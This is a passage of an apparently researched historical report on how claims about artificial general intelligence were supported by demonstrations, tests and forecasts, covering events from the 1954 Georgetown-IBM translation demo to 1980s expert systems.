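# Claims about artificial general intelligence and the capabilities shown to support them, 1954 to 2026

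## What it means to show that a machine can do something

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive ability. Most AI systems so far have been narrow, meaning that their makers built them for one task, such as playing chess, or for a small family of tasks. Researchers have predicted AGI since the 1950s. Because it did not exist, they had to ask newspapers, government agencies, volunteers and investors to believe in it in advance, and the evidence they could offer was usually a demonstration of a more limited machine. In January 1954, reporters in New York watched an IBM computer translate Russian sentences into English at an event IBM held with Georgetown University. The claim that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra came in September 2026. The two machines have almost nothing in common, but in both cases newspaper readers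 had to judge how much to infer from what the makers had chosen to show.

Thais (2024) points out in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that scientists have no agreed definition of AGI, and they differ widely on how near it is. Nobody can check a claim that a system "is AGI" until the speaker says which definition they mean.

### Four levels of evidence

An assertion here means a statement that a system can or will do something, made without any means of checking it. It is the weakest kind of support for a claim. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, said in 2015 that self-driving was almost a solved problem, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2017 that it was already achievable. Such assertions have some value, because the speaker may know things that outsiders do not and may have a reputation to lose. But they are direct evidence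 only of what the speaker believes or wants, and indirect evidence of what the machine can do. The same is true of warnings. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, use the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' account of a technology's powers and raises alarm on that basis.

A demonstration is a performance that a system's makers arrange for an audience. If nobody cheated, it establishes that the system did this particular thing on this occasion. When informed people have held that no machine could do the thing at all, a single honest demonstration is enough to refute them. But the audience cannot tell how often the system succeeds, because they do not know how many attempts came before, or what else it can do, because the makers picked the task.

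In a test, someone other than the makers chooses the tasks, and the scoring rule is fixed beforehand. This makes it possible to estimate a success rate with a margin of error. If a system solves 20 of 100 tasks drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks is roughly 12% to 28%. Researchers often compare systems using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The weak point is the inference from performance on the tasks to the ability they are supposed to measure. Thais cites work by Niven and Kao on BERT, a Google language model that had done well on a benchmark of argument comprehension. They traced its score to accidental statistical cues in the data set, so the score did not measure comprehension of arguments.

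The fourth level is open use, in which people whom the makers did not select use the system for their own purposes. This exposes failures that nobody thought to test for. An outside audit of a widely used sepsis predictor from the healthcare software company Epic found that, contrary to the company's claims, it missed most cases of sepsis and raised many false alarms. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. Raji and colleagues selected 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, from a database of over 800 reported incidents. They sorted the causes into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. The last category covers capabilities that a seller had overstated, misrepresented or made up.

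However, practical use is better at exposing failure than at measuring success. In *The Golem at Large*, the sociologists Collins and Pinch describe the Patriot, an American missile meant to shoot down Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Its successes were hard to count, even though a ballistic warhead either explodes on the ground or does not. American forces fired 159 Patriots at 47 Scuds. Early reports gave complete success, and then 42 out of 45. As US government agencies investigated further, the figure fell to 60% overall, then to 25% "with confidence", then to 9% with complete confidence, and by a congressional hearing in April 1992 to one Scud destroyed in Saudi Arabia and perhaps one in Israel. The war had not been set up to measure how well the Patriot worked. The low figures count only the hits of which investigators could be sure, and the true number may have been higher.

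Formal tests also have this problem, which Collins and Pinch call the experimenter's regress. Researchers cannot be sure that a test was done properly until they know the right result, which is what the test was meant to find. When an AI system scores badly, its makers can say that the testers set it up wrongly, and when it scores well, sceptics can say that the questions were in its training data, and each objection is sometimes correct.

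### Claims about machines that do not exist yet

All four levels assume that a machine exists. Only the first is directly available for a future system, and anything shown in the meantime is evidence about a different machine that exists now. The argument must then give a reason to think that what was shown of the present machine will also hold for the future one.

In physics, theory often connects a demonstration to the broader claim it supports. An article in Europhysics News (2023) distinguishes discovery experiments, whose results are unknown in advance, from demonstration experiments, which confirm a phenomenon that well-established theory already predicts unambiguously. A demonstration of this kind is strong evidence because the theory also predicts what else must follow. Nobody has had a theory that strong connecting success on a small problem in AI with success on the large one. The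 favourite candidate of recent years is the idea that larger models and more data will lead to general ability. Thais points out that scale had brought impressive results on particular tasks, but no one had proved it to be the right route in general.

Generality is harder to demonstrate than a single ability. If a system gets 30 tasks right out of 30 drawn at random from one domain, an observer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate in that domain is below about one in ten (a system that failed 9.5% of the time would have a 5% chance of getting all 30 right, since 0.905^30 is about 0.05). Even this bound depends on random sampling, and nobody knows how to sample at random from "the full range of human cognitive ability", so the tasks shown always reflect somebody's judgement of what matters.

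A claim about the future is also hard to refute. If a present system fails, its makers can reply that the next one will do better, and they may well be right. Unless the forecast includes a date and a result that would count as failure, no observation can count against it or do much to support it.

### How a true performance can mislead

Outright fakery is the simplest way a demonstration can mislead, but perhaps not the most important. Makers can also mislead an audience, on purpose or not, when everything they show really happened.

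Selection means showing the best of several attempts without saying how many there were. If a robot succeeds at a task 20% of the time, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. With 21 attempts, that chance passes 99%. Its makers can film every attempt and publish only a success. Someone watching that video could not tell the robot from one that succeeds 90% of the time.

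Restricting the domain misleads an audience in a similar way, even when no takes are discarded. The makers limit the vocabulary, the lighting or the objects on the table to what the system can handle. The audience sees the system do something a person can do and assumes it has a person's other abilities. The makers may be deceived too. Thais mentions disease-prediction tools that work on images from one hospital and fail on those from another.

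Hidden human help can also make a machine look more capable than it is. In *Improvised Comedy as a Turing Test*, Mathewson and Mirowski (2017) describe stage shows in which they performed with a chatbot that spoke through a small humanoid robot. In some scenes, a person secretly supplied the robot's lines. When the performers told the audience beforehand that it would have to distinguish a human-run scene from an AI-run one, and then played both, nearly everyone chose correctly. When they played only the human-run scene and asked afterwards whether anyone had suspected a person was behind it, about half the audience believed that an AI had performed flawlessly. Mathewson and Mirowski call these observations anecdotal, and people at a comedy show come to suspend disbelief. Still, the two conditions differed mainly in whether the audience had a warning and a second scene for comparison, and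 audiences at product launches seldom get either.

Editors can cut a long wait, a mistake or an engineer's hint from a film of a demonstration, and they can speed up the footage. Every frame is genuine, but the viewer gets the wrong idea of how fast and reliable the machine is.

The remaining two ways affect tests as much as shows. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which means the model may have recalled an answer that the tester thinks it reasoned out. This can happen without dishonesty, because a developer who trains on a large part of the public internet will pick up published benchmarks too. The usual remedy is a hidden test set, made up of benchmark tasks kept from the developers. Even then, developers can learn a little about the hidden tasks from their scores. In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu was caught submitting entries to the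 scoring server of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, far more often than the rules allowed. This let it keep whichever variant happened to do best, which is another case of selection, this time within a test.

Finally, a score depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test that controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. Some harness is unavoidable, and a good one may be a legitimate part of the product. But if engineers build the harness for a particular test and work the structure of the problems into it, part of the score is due to their work. Anyone comparing two scores needs to know whether the harness was the same. This question came up again with the results of late 2026.

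### What a success is worth

These distortions share an effect that can be put in numbers. How far a piece of evidence should move a reasonable person depends on the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is that

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an observer gives a claim about a machine a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the machine's makers then stage a successful demonstration. Success might be 90% likely if the claim is true and 60% likely if it is false, because skilled people who control the task, the setting and the number of rehearsals can often make a demonstration succeed anyway. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9 and the observer's belief rises to about 14%. If the makers instead used a blind test on tasks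 they had not seen, the machine might have a 90% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The ratio would be 18, so from the same starting odds, a pass would bring the odds to 2 to 1 and raise belief to about 67%.

| Evidence | Chance of success if the claim is true | Chance of success if it is false | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
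| Staged demonstration | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Blind test | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |

The figures are invented, but the asymmetry in the first row is general. A staged demonstration is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds, because its makers had every chance to prevent the failure. Repetition does not help much either. Seven successful demonstrations would together provide nearly as much evidence as the one blind test (1.5^7 is about 17) if they were independent, but demonstrations by the same team with the same script are not independent.

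The same arithmetic applies to the filmed robot. In a single attempt announced in advance, a machine that succeeds 90% of the time is 4.5 times as likely to succeed as one that succeeds 20% of the time. If the video shows the best of ten takes, the ratio falls to about 1.12. The video looks the same in either case, but with ten takes it provides almost no evidence of which machine was filmed.

Disputes over demonstrations are mostly about how easily the makers could have produced the same result with a machine that lacked the ability. Enthusiasts and sceptics can disagree about this even when they agree on everything that happened. Outsiders rarely have the information to settle it, so before asking for another demonstration, they have reason to ask how many attempts were made, how the tasks were chosen and what part people played.

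### Witnesses and theatre

Early experimental science had to solve a version of this problem. *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), by the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, studies the experiments of Robert Boyle, who from 1659 had a machine that could pump the air out of a glass vessel. Shapin's *Pump and Circumstance* (1984) describes how Boyle turned what happened in the vessel into accepted fact. What one man had seen alone did not count, so Boyle worked in front of witnesses and named the important ones, among them the Oxford professors Wallis and Ward and the young Christopher Wren. His collaborator Robert Hooke proposed that those present at the Royal Society's experiments sign the record. For people who could not attend, Boyle wrote reports detailed enough for them to picture the scene, which Shapin calls virtual witnessing. Boyle also published instructions so that others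 could repeat the work, but very few did, because air-pumps were expensive and unreliable. Only a handful existed in the 1660s, and Boyle complained that in five or six years he had heard of one or two brought into working order.

In practice, much depended on who the witnesses were. Shapin notes in *The House of Experiment* that Boyle never named more than three for any experiment, though the Society's publicist wrote of sixty or a hundred. The reports hardly mention the paid technicians who worked the apparatus, except when something broke. A gentleman's word counted because people assumed he had no financial reason to give it. A witness's rank is a poor guide to truth, but the worry about financial motives was sound, and it applies with some force when a company's staff vouch for its product.

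Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguished in 1988 between an experiment, whose outcome is in doubt and whose meaning specialists may dispute, and a display of virtuosity, in which practised people produce an effect they have already mastered. His example was a train crash staged in July 1984 by Britain's electricity board, which moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy flasks. The board drove a diesel locomotive into one of the flasks at a hundred miles an hour in front of television cameras, and the flask survived. Its engineers had already spent about four years on the flasks and run more than a hundred tests, so they had good reason to expect this result. Millions saw the crash, and Collins and Pinch (2002) record in *Crash!* that the board's chairman said people who were not convinced by it would not be convinced by anything. The crash tested only one flask in one kind of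 accident, and Collins and Pinch judge that conclusions about safety from it were less clear than they looked.

Collins calls this general pattern "distance lends enchantment". In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he explains that the further people are from the scientific work, the more decisively perfect, or wrong, it looks to them. Outsiders see only the result, without the skill and adjustment that specialists know went into it. Television viewers in 1984 felt that they had seen for themselves, but a camera crew and a board of engineers had prepared what they saw.

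Demonstrations are routine in the computer industry. According to Perriam's (2018) review of research on demonstrations, Wally Smith interviewed people who present software to large organisations and came to regard the sales demonstration as a "theatre of use", in which the presenter acts out a future where the customer already has the product. Smith compares this with a salesman vacuuming a householder's carpet when both people understand that he is not really cleaning the floor. In *Demo or Die*, the software designers Wagner and Capucciati (1996) described the demonstration they made for SunSoft as primarily a marketing tool and not a product. Catelijne Coopmans, who worked inside a medical-imaging company while studying it, saw colleagues arrange demonstrations to hide the fact that some features did not yet exist or work well enough.

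This may do little harm between a seller and an experienced buyer, since the buyer discounts it. It causes trouble when people who do not know the convention see the performance in a news report or short film and believe the machine can already do what was acted out.

### How strict to be

Thais defines AI hype strictly, as any performance claim, story about capability or description of a system that lacks support from evidence or rigorous theory. Evidence means properly designed, reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment and are described exactly, so a high score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, should not be called language understanding. Theory means provable derivation from statistics or mathematics. Thais places the burden of proof on researchers and developers, because they make the claims first and outsiders often lack the access to check them.

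The argument for such severity is that researchers have an incentive to exaggerate. When money is plentiful and deadlines are short, they gain by overstating how fast and how original their work is and by playing down doubts about safety and reliability. Thais, following Steve Rayner, calls this the novelty trap. It misleads customers, and it also harms research, because money and students go to the advertised approach and the alternatives are left untried.

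Taken literally, though, the rule would forbid nearly every reason people have given for starting a project. No experiment on an unbuilt machine can be reproduced, and a funder who paid only for established results would be paying for finished work. Boyle could afford his air-pump because he was the son of an earl. For others, Shapin observes, sharing the cost of instruments was a major justification for founding scientific societies. Members had to contribute money before they had the facts, so somebody had to tell them what the instrument might be good for.

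Self-driving cars are evidence for both sides. The statements of 2015 and 2017 lacked adequate support and were wrong when they were made. In 2024, Thais wrote that safe and reliable autonomous vehicles were not on the immediate horizon. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, although California had just barred them from freeways. Confident promises and confident denials therefore both need support, even though an unsupported claim can turn out roughly true some years late.

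It is reasonable to judge claims about what a machine can do now more strictly than forecasts. A developer who makes a claim about the present has the machine and can let others test it, so an honest developer can meet the strict rule with little difficulty. A forecaster cannot meet that rule but can still give the grounds for the forecast, rough odds, a date, and the result that would count as failure. Musk's 2015 remark does not meet even this looser standard, because it said "almost" without giving a date.

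## 1954 to 1974: press demonstrations and the government reviews that followed

### Sixty Russian sentences

Before 1954, machine translation consisted of proposals, exercises on paper and a few trials with punched cards. Leon Dostert, the head of Georgetown University's language institute, went to the field's first conference in 1952 as a sceptic and left thinking that one small working experiment would be worth more than further theory. IBM's Thomas J. Watson was an old friend of his, and the company provided a 701 computer, a programmer and its New York headquarters for the experiment.

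In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the historian John Hutchins reconstructs how the system worked. Its dictionary held about 250 Russian words, stems and endings, each with one or two English equivalents and a set of code numbers. Six rules used the codes to choose between equivalents, swap neighbouring words or leave a word out. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle". Its code directed the computer to check the ending that followed. The ending *-a* carried the number 222, which meant "take the second equivalent", so *ugla* was translated as "angle". The program had no grammatical categories such as noun or verb, and its rules seldom used information from more than two or three adjacent words.

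Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin chose the sentences first and put into the dictionary only what those sentences needed. There were just over sixty, mostly short statements about chemistry such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." None contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. With more nouns in the dictionary, the program could have translated other chemistry sentences of the same few patterns. It could not have done the same with the dozen or so sentences on general subjects, because Garvin had designed special entries and codes for them. Rival researchers complained that the machine was in effect retrieving these sentences whole from memory, and Hutchins thinks they were right. Newspapers printed the general sentences most widely because their readers could judge them, although they were the weakest evidence that the program could translate.

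IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the event an unqualified success and quoted Dostert as saying that the feasibility of electronic translation was now "definitely established". It gave the speed as two and a half lines per second in one place and one sentence every six or seven seconds in another. It described all the translations as smooth, but Ubell (1954) reported in the New York Herald Tribune that the machine had two "nervous breakdowns", in which it made random errors. Many reporters were impressed that the woman who punched the cards knew no Russian, but this had no bearing on the machine's ability, since she only had to copy letters.

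In the release, Dostert also cautioned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, and he called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. But he forecast that in "five, perhaps three years" machines might well be translating in important areas of several languages. The front-page New York Times report, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), added that IBM would have a special translating machine ready in three to five years, and that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

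The problem with the forecast is clearest in Dostert's estimate, reported by Ubell, that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times the experiment's vocabulary with about 17 times its rules. The experiment did not show how the number of rules grows with the number of words, because its designers had picked the words and rules to fit each other. It was, however, the first demonstration that a commercial computer could carry out a translation procedure.

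The demonstration also brought in money, which Hutchins thinks was probably its more important purpose. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director was another friend of Dostert's, sent Georgetown about $400,000 over three years through the National Science Foundation, and later nearly $1.5 million more. The new team of more than twenty researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then dropped it, so the money funded methods that nobody had yet demonstrated. Groups at MIT, in Britain, in Italy and in the Soviet Union soon started work too. A Soviet prototype of 1956 had only 952 English words, but this was no obstacle in itself, because its designers had coded the words by grammatical category and could extend the system to new subjects.

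Hutchins does not regard the 1954 event as a fraud. He distinguishes it from a demonstration in England in September 1961, where a group that had left Georgetown showed excellent translations from Pravda but refused every request to try the system on another Russian text.

### The perceptron and its publicity

On 7 July 1958, the US Navy presented the perceptron, a machine that had not yet been built, to reporters in Washington. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed it as a network of simple units that would learn to classify images, and the Weather Bureau's IBM 704 computer simulated it for the demonstration. The New York Times reported the next day that the computer received cards marked with squares on either the left or the right, and that after about fifty trials it began to respond differently to each kind. According to the same report, the Navy expected the finished device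 to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes the idea of conscious brains reproducing on an assembly line to Rosenblatt himself. The Times reported him as saying that this was possible in principle. Five days after its first story, the Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself," according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

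In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1961) blamed the popular press, comparing it to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and quoting an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He wrote that the perceptron was above all a model of the brain and that he had not meant it as an invention for recognising patterns. This defence is only partly convincing. In the summer of the demonstration, Rosenblatt (1958) announced in his laboratory's magazine the coming birth of a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". That claim rested on a theorem about a version of the perceptron whose simulation was still under way. The simpler version, which he had already simulated, could learn categories that an experimenter imposed on it, but without that training it ended up giving the same answer to everything it was shown. However, the article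 also warned readers not to expect practical uses soon, which the newspapers could have reported.

Later tests showed that a perceptron could learn to recognize shapes but was far from being able to read. Albert Murray of Rosenblatt's laboratory reported some of the results in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (1961). In one experiment, a perceptron responded to its target letter in all ten trials, but it also responded in 53 of 90 trials with other letters. It did better with simple shapes. After training on the letter X, it identified all 78 Xs and mistook 17% of the other figures for Xs.

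The CIA's photographic centre had too few people to examine spy-plane and satellite film, and considered the perceptron from 1963 to 1966. O'Connor (2022), in *Undercover Algorithm*, found the declassified papers. John Cain, the centre's head of research, thought such systems promising but noted that someone first had to standardise the scale and orientation of each image. Rosenblatt's 1958 article had dismissed that step as extremely cumbersome and offered the perceptron as a way to avoid it. The centre's next contract for automatic target recognition, in January 1966, did not include the perceptron.

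### Predictions with dates

In a lecture in November 1957, published in 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the following ten years. Their working program, the Logic Theorist, had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on the foundations of mathematics.

| Prediction | Result by 1968 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
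| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | False: the best programs played like modest club players | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | False | True late: in 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem from the 1930s, and AI systems have since proved weightier results |
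| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | False on most readings | True late on a lenient reading: from the 1980s David Cope's software wrote pieces in the style of Bach that some listeners took for his |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | False | Still false, though computer models became common in parts of psychology |

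None of the four predictions came true on time, and at least two came true about thirty years late. They would have badly misled anyone planning a budget in 1958, but anyone who concluded in 1968 that computers would never play championship chess would also have been wrong. The predictions were still better made than most from this period because a reader could check them. The chess prediction is the best of them because it names a definite event, while the phrase "accepted by critics" in another leaves room to argue about which critics and how many.

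Forecasts became more ambitious and more loosely worded in the 1960s. Simon expected machines to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, as Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. That is close to AGI as this report uses the term. Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected his own forecast to come true "within a generation".

### Whether a first step leads to the goal

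The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the reasoning behind such forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He saw the same thing happen in translation, problem-solving, game-playing and pattern recognition: quick early success on simple cases, then a slowdown. Researchers took the early success as progress towards general intelligence, and Dreyfus replied that by this standard the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. He thought alchemists had made the same mistake when their skill at extracting mercury from what looked like dirt encouraged them to go on trying to make gold. He also argued that people ignore irrelevant possibilities and tolerate ambiguity without working through explicit rules, and he did not believe that programs which relied on such rules could match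 this.

Dreyfus's logic is sound, but it does not show which successes are dead ends. A reporter who had watched both the Georgetown and perceptron demonstrations could not have told which method had a future. Georgetown's 1954 coding was a dead end, since its own researchers gave it up. Neural networks descended from the perceptron now recognise faces and translate speech, as the Navy's publicity had promised, though they needed more layers and much faster computers. O'Connor adds that Rosenblatt had only a handful of images to train on.

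Dreyfus remarked in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, but in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT. The loss showed that his remark was out of date, but it did not answer his objection about first steps.

The most admired demonstration of the period was SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. It held typed conversations in English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and could move objects with a simulated arm. If someone told it to grasp "the pyramid" when there were several, it asked which one. It could work out what "it" referred to, plan several moves to clear a space, and answer questions about what it had done and why. The demonstration was persuasive because people do these things when they understand language, and no program had combined them so well.

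SHRDLU could do this because its database contained every object on the table and every property an object could have. To find what "the big red block" meant, it searched a short list. If it could not prove that something was so, it could usually treat it as false, because no facts existed outside the database. Neither shortcut works in a kitchen or a newspaper article, where most of what a speaker or writer relies on is unstated and nobody has a complete list of the objects. The method needed a complete description of the world, which few places other than the blocks world had, so a larger dictionary would not have helped.

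In a 1991 interview with the Charles Babbage Institute, an archive for the history of computing, Winograd explained that he had worked through SHRDLU's published dialogue line by line. A visitor who typed a question close to one in the dialogue would probably get an answer, but he had never tried to make a system that other people could use. He said the pressure was to produce something that could be shown. Under the four levels of evidence, SHRDLU was a very good demonstration, but nobody took it to the level of a test.

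### What ALPAC measured

By 1964 the American agencies that paid for machine translation wanted to know what their money was producing. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC based its 1966 report partly on figures it gathered on how many translations the government needed and what they cost, and it found no shortage of human translators. It also reported an experiment by the psychologist John Carroll, in which readers rated sentences from human and machine translations of the same Russian text for clarity and faithfulness to the original. The machine translations scored markedly worse on both. In 1969 Pierce wrote a similarly hostile letter about speech recognition.

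The committee's best-known conclusion was that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Hutchins shows that one argument for it was faulty. The committee printed sentences from Dostert's 1954 system, which needed no correction, beside output from a later Georgetown system at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, which needed a good deal of correction. It concluded that the "deceptively encouraging" early results had not lasted. But the later system was translating ordinary text, while the 1954 system had a dictionary made for its own examples. The comparison therefore made twelve years of work look like a decline, when the researchers had moved on to a far harder task.

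Most US government funding for machine translation stopped for about a decade, although ALPAC had recommended support for computational linguistics and for tools to help human translators. Machine translation remained in use in some places, since scientists who wanted the gist of a Russian paper could put up with poor English. Oak Ridge, the American nuclear laboratory, kept using a Georgetown program into the 1970s, and the US Air Force adopted Systran, the work of a former Georgetown researcher, in 1970.

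### Lighthill's judgement and McCarthy's answer

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers but ran no tests. He delivered his report in 1972, and the council published it in 1973 with replies from others.

Lighthill sorted the field into advanced automation, the study of the brain with the help of computers, and a "bridge" between the two, mainly work on robots and general problem-solving. He approved of the first two to the extent that they served engineering and biology. He thought the bridge had failed, and that discoveries in every part of the field had fallen short of the large effect researchers had promised. His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers 10 possible moves at each step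 has 100 sequences to search after two steps and a million after six, so a method that works on a toy problem can become useless on a slightly larger one. When programs did well on harder problems, he gave most of the credit to the knowledge people had built into them about those particular problems.

John McCarthy, who had named the field and was running Stanford's AI laboratory, published a reply in 1974. He objected first that Lighthill's classification left no place for AI as a science of its own, which studies how any system can represent facts and solve problems, whether or not the results have industrial uses or explain the brain. If the middle category is judged only as a bridge between the other two, it will look worthless when it contributes little to either. McCarthy also pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that much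 of their work was finding ways to limit the search. This is a fair answer to the charge of ignorance, but it does not show that the methods found so far were good enough.

McCarthy criticized AI demonstrations as severely as any outsider did. He wrote that much work in AI had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes the fact without identifying the mechanism that made it possible. He wanted researchers to explain their programs well enough for others to learn from them, which public demonstrations seldom do.

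### Whether exaggeration caused the cuts

The common account that researchers promised too much, failed to deliver and lost their funding is strongest for machine translation. Hutchins describes sponsors who accepted optimistic forecasts too uncritically and spent too freely, and ALPAC measured later systems against the 1954 demonstration. Even there, the timing fits poorly, because the CIA had ended its support for Georgetown in 1963, three years before ALPAC's report. The cost and quality of machine translation would also have given a careful sponsor reason to stop, even without the press demonstrations.

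In a CIA memo from March 1963, O'Connor found a reference to the Navy withdrawing its money from the perceptron, six years before Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. The book proved that the simplest networks could not learn certain distinctions, and it is usually said to have ended neural network research. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this account owed much to the rise of a rival school, whose researchers wrote programs out of explicit symbols and rules. They were building up their own institutions and funding, and the story that critics had shown why neural networks had to be abandoned helped to justify them.

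The historian Jon Agar (2020) found that Britain's Science Research Council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so his report was less independent than it appeared. Agar also traces its conclusions to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Given that belief, Lighthill might well have written much the same report even if AI researchers had promised nothing. After the report, support for AI in Britain shrank, and work continued at only a few universities.

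American AI laboratories depended mainly on the Defense Department, whose funding was affected by a law as well as by disappointment with AI. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the department from paying for research without a direct military purpose, which affected many kinds of basic research. The historian Thomas Haigh (2023) goes further and argues that the United States had no "AI winter" in the 1970s, because the number of people in the field kept growing through the decade.

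## 1976 to 2005: from demonstrations to common tests

### Names and unwritten programs

*Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) described the habits that spread the "look ma, no hands" disease, which McCarthy had complained of two years earlier. Drew McDermott wrote that AI had always been on the border of crackpottery. He wanted researchers to stop fooling themselves about what their programs did, but he did not want the field to become timid, because he thought that pursuing weird ideas was the only way to make progress.

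McDermott called one habit the "wishful mnemonic". The names programmers give to parts of a program make no difference to what the computer does. But if a researcher calls the main loop UNDERSTAND, both the researcher and readers will tend to assume that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it carried out some part of understanding. He made the same complaint about Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program whose name, he said, had caused a lot of needless excitement.

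In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) points out that researchers also name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure. When programs beat the human scores on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, news outlets ran headlines saying that a machine had outperformed people at understanding language, although the benchmark tested only a very limited version of that ability.

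McDermott also attacked papers about unfinished programs. One of his section headings repeated a common admission in such papers, that only a preliminary version of the program had actually been implemented. As Jocelyn Ireson-Paine summarises the argument, a researcher finds the shortcomings of version I and then acts as though this amounted to writing version II. The problem then looks solved, so others have little reason to work on it, and an exaggerated claim can prevent the research that might have made it true. McDermott wanted to read a few carefully documented failures instead. He admitted to these faults himself and thought other fields had equally bad ones. But his remedies relied on self-restraint, and a researcher competing for grants had little to gain from a dull name or a published failure.

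### The panel in Austin

By 1984 companies were selling AI programs called expert systems, which apply long lists of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. *Thinking About Thinking* (Johnson, 1984) reported from that summer's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, which drew more than 3,000 people, two thirds of them from outside universities. The association's first conference, in 1980, had drawn about 800. One company claimed in its brochure, "We've built a better brain". Yet Mycin, a well-known expert system for bacterial infections, had no model of the human body, and no expert system had anything that McCarthy would have called common sense.

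*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the closing panel's discussion of what would happen if the buyers were disappointed. McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, military projects failed, every startup collapsed, funding disappeared and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. Some people were already calling this an "AI winter". Mitchell quotes the passage as a warning, but McDermott also said he did not think even a milder version was very likely.

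The panellists disagreed about how disappointment would lead to cuts. Roger Schank of Yale, who had his own AI company, thought the press was irrelevant and big business was the danger. He said companies were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, and that when those groups produced little, company presidents would complain to senior people at the Defense Department. Schank also recalled telling a colleague ten years earlier that he could solve certain problems in ten years, which he had not done.

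John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (no relation to Drew), a leading builder of expert systems, doubted that disappointment would drive buyers away. He had built R1, which worked out the parts needed for customers' computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. In his experience buyers were cautious, and he expected those who had hoped for too much to become better informed and keep buying. Someone in the audience then asked him to name successful expert systems other than R1. He named several, but said he did not know how widely their owners used them or how much money they saved, which was the information a buyer needed.

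In March 1985 Melanie Mitchell, then at the start of her career, made a related complaint in a letter to the magazine Popular Computing. She thought building genuinely intelligent programs was a valid but distant goal, and that triumphant claims would make real progress look insignificant by comparison. She quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that people who made such promises were spending "the only capital science has to offer: its good name".

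The AI winter came at roughly the same time as in Drew McDermott's scenario. When Mitchell received her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to use the words "artificial intelligence" in job applications.

### Demonstrations on a schedule

One of the military projects in McDermott's scenario was the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the Defense Department's advanced research agency, DARPA. The department spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. DARPA's founding plan for the initiative, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed three applications that military officers could picture: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and an adviser for commanders in battle. The plan called for yearly demonstrations of increasingly complex prototypes of each.

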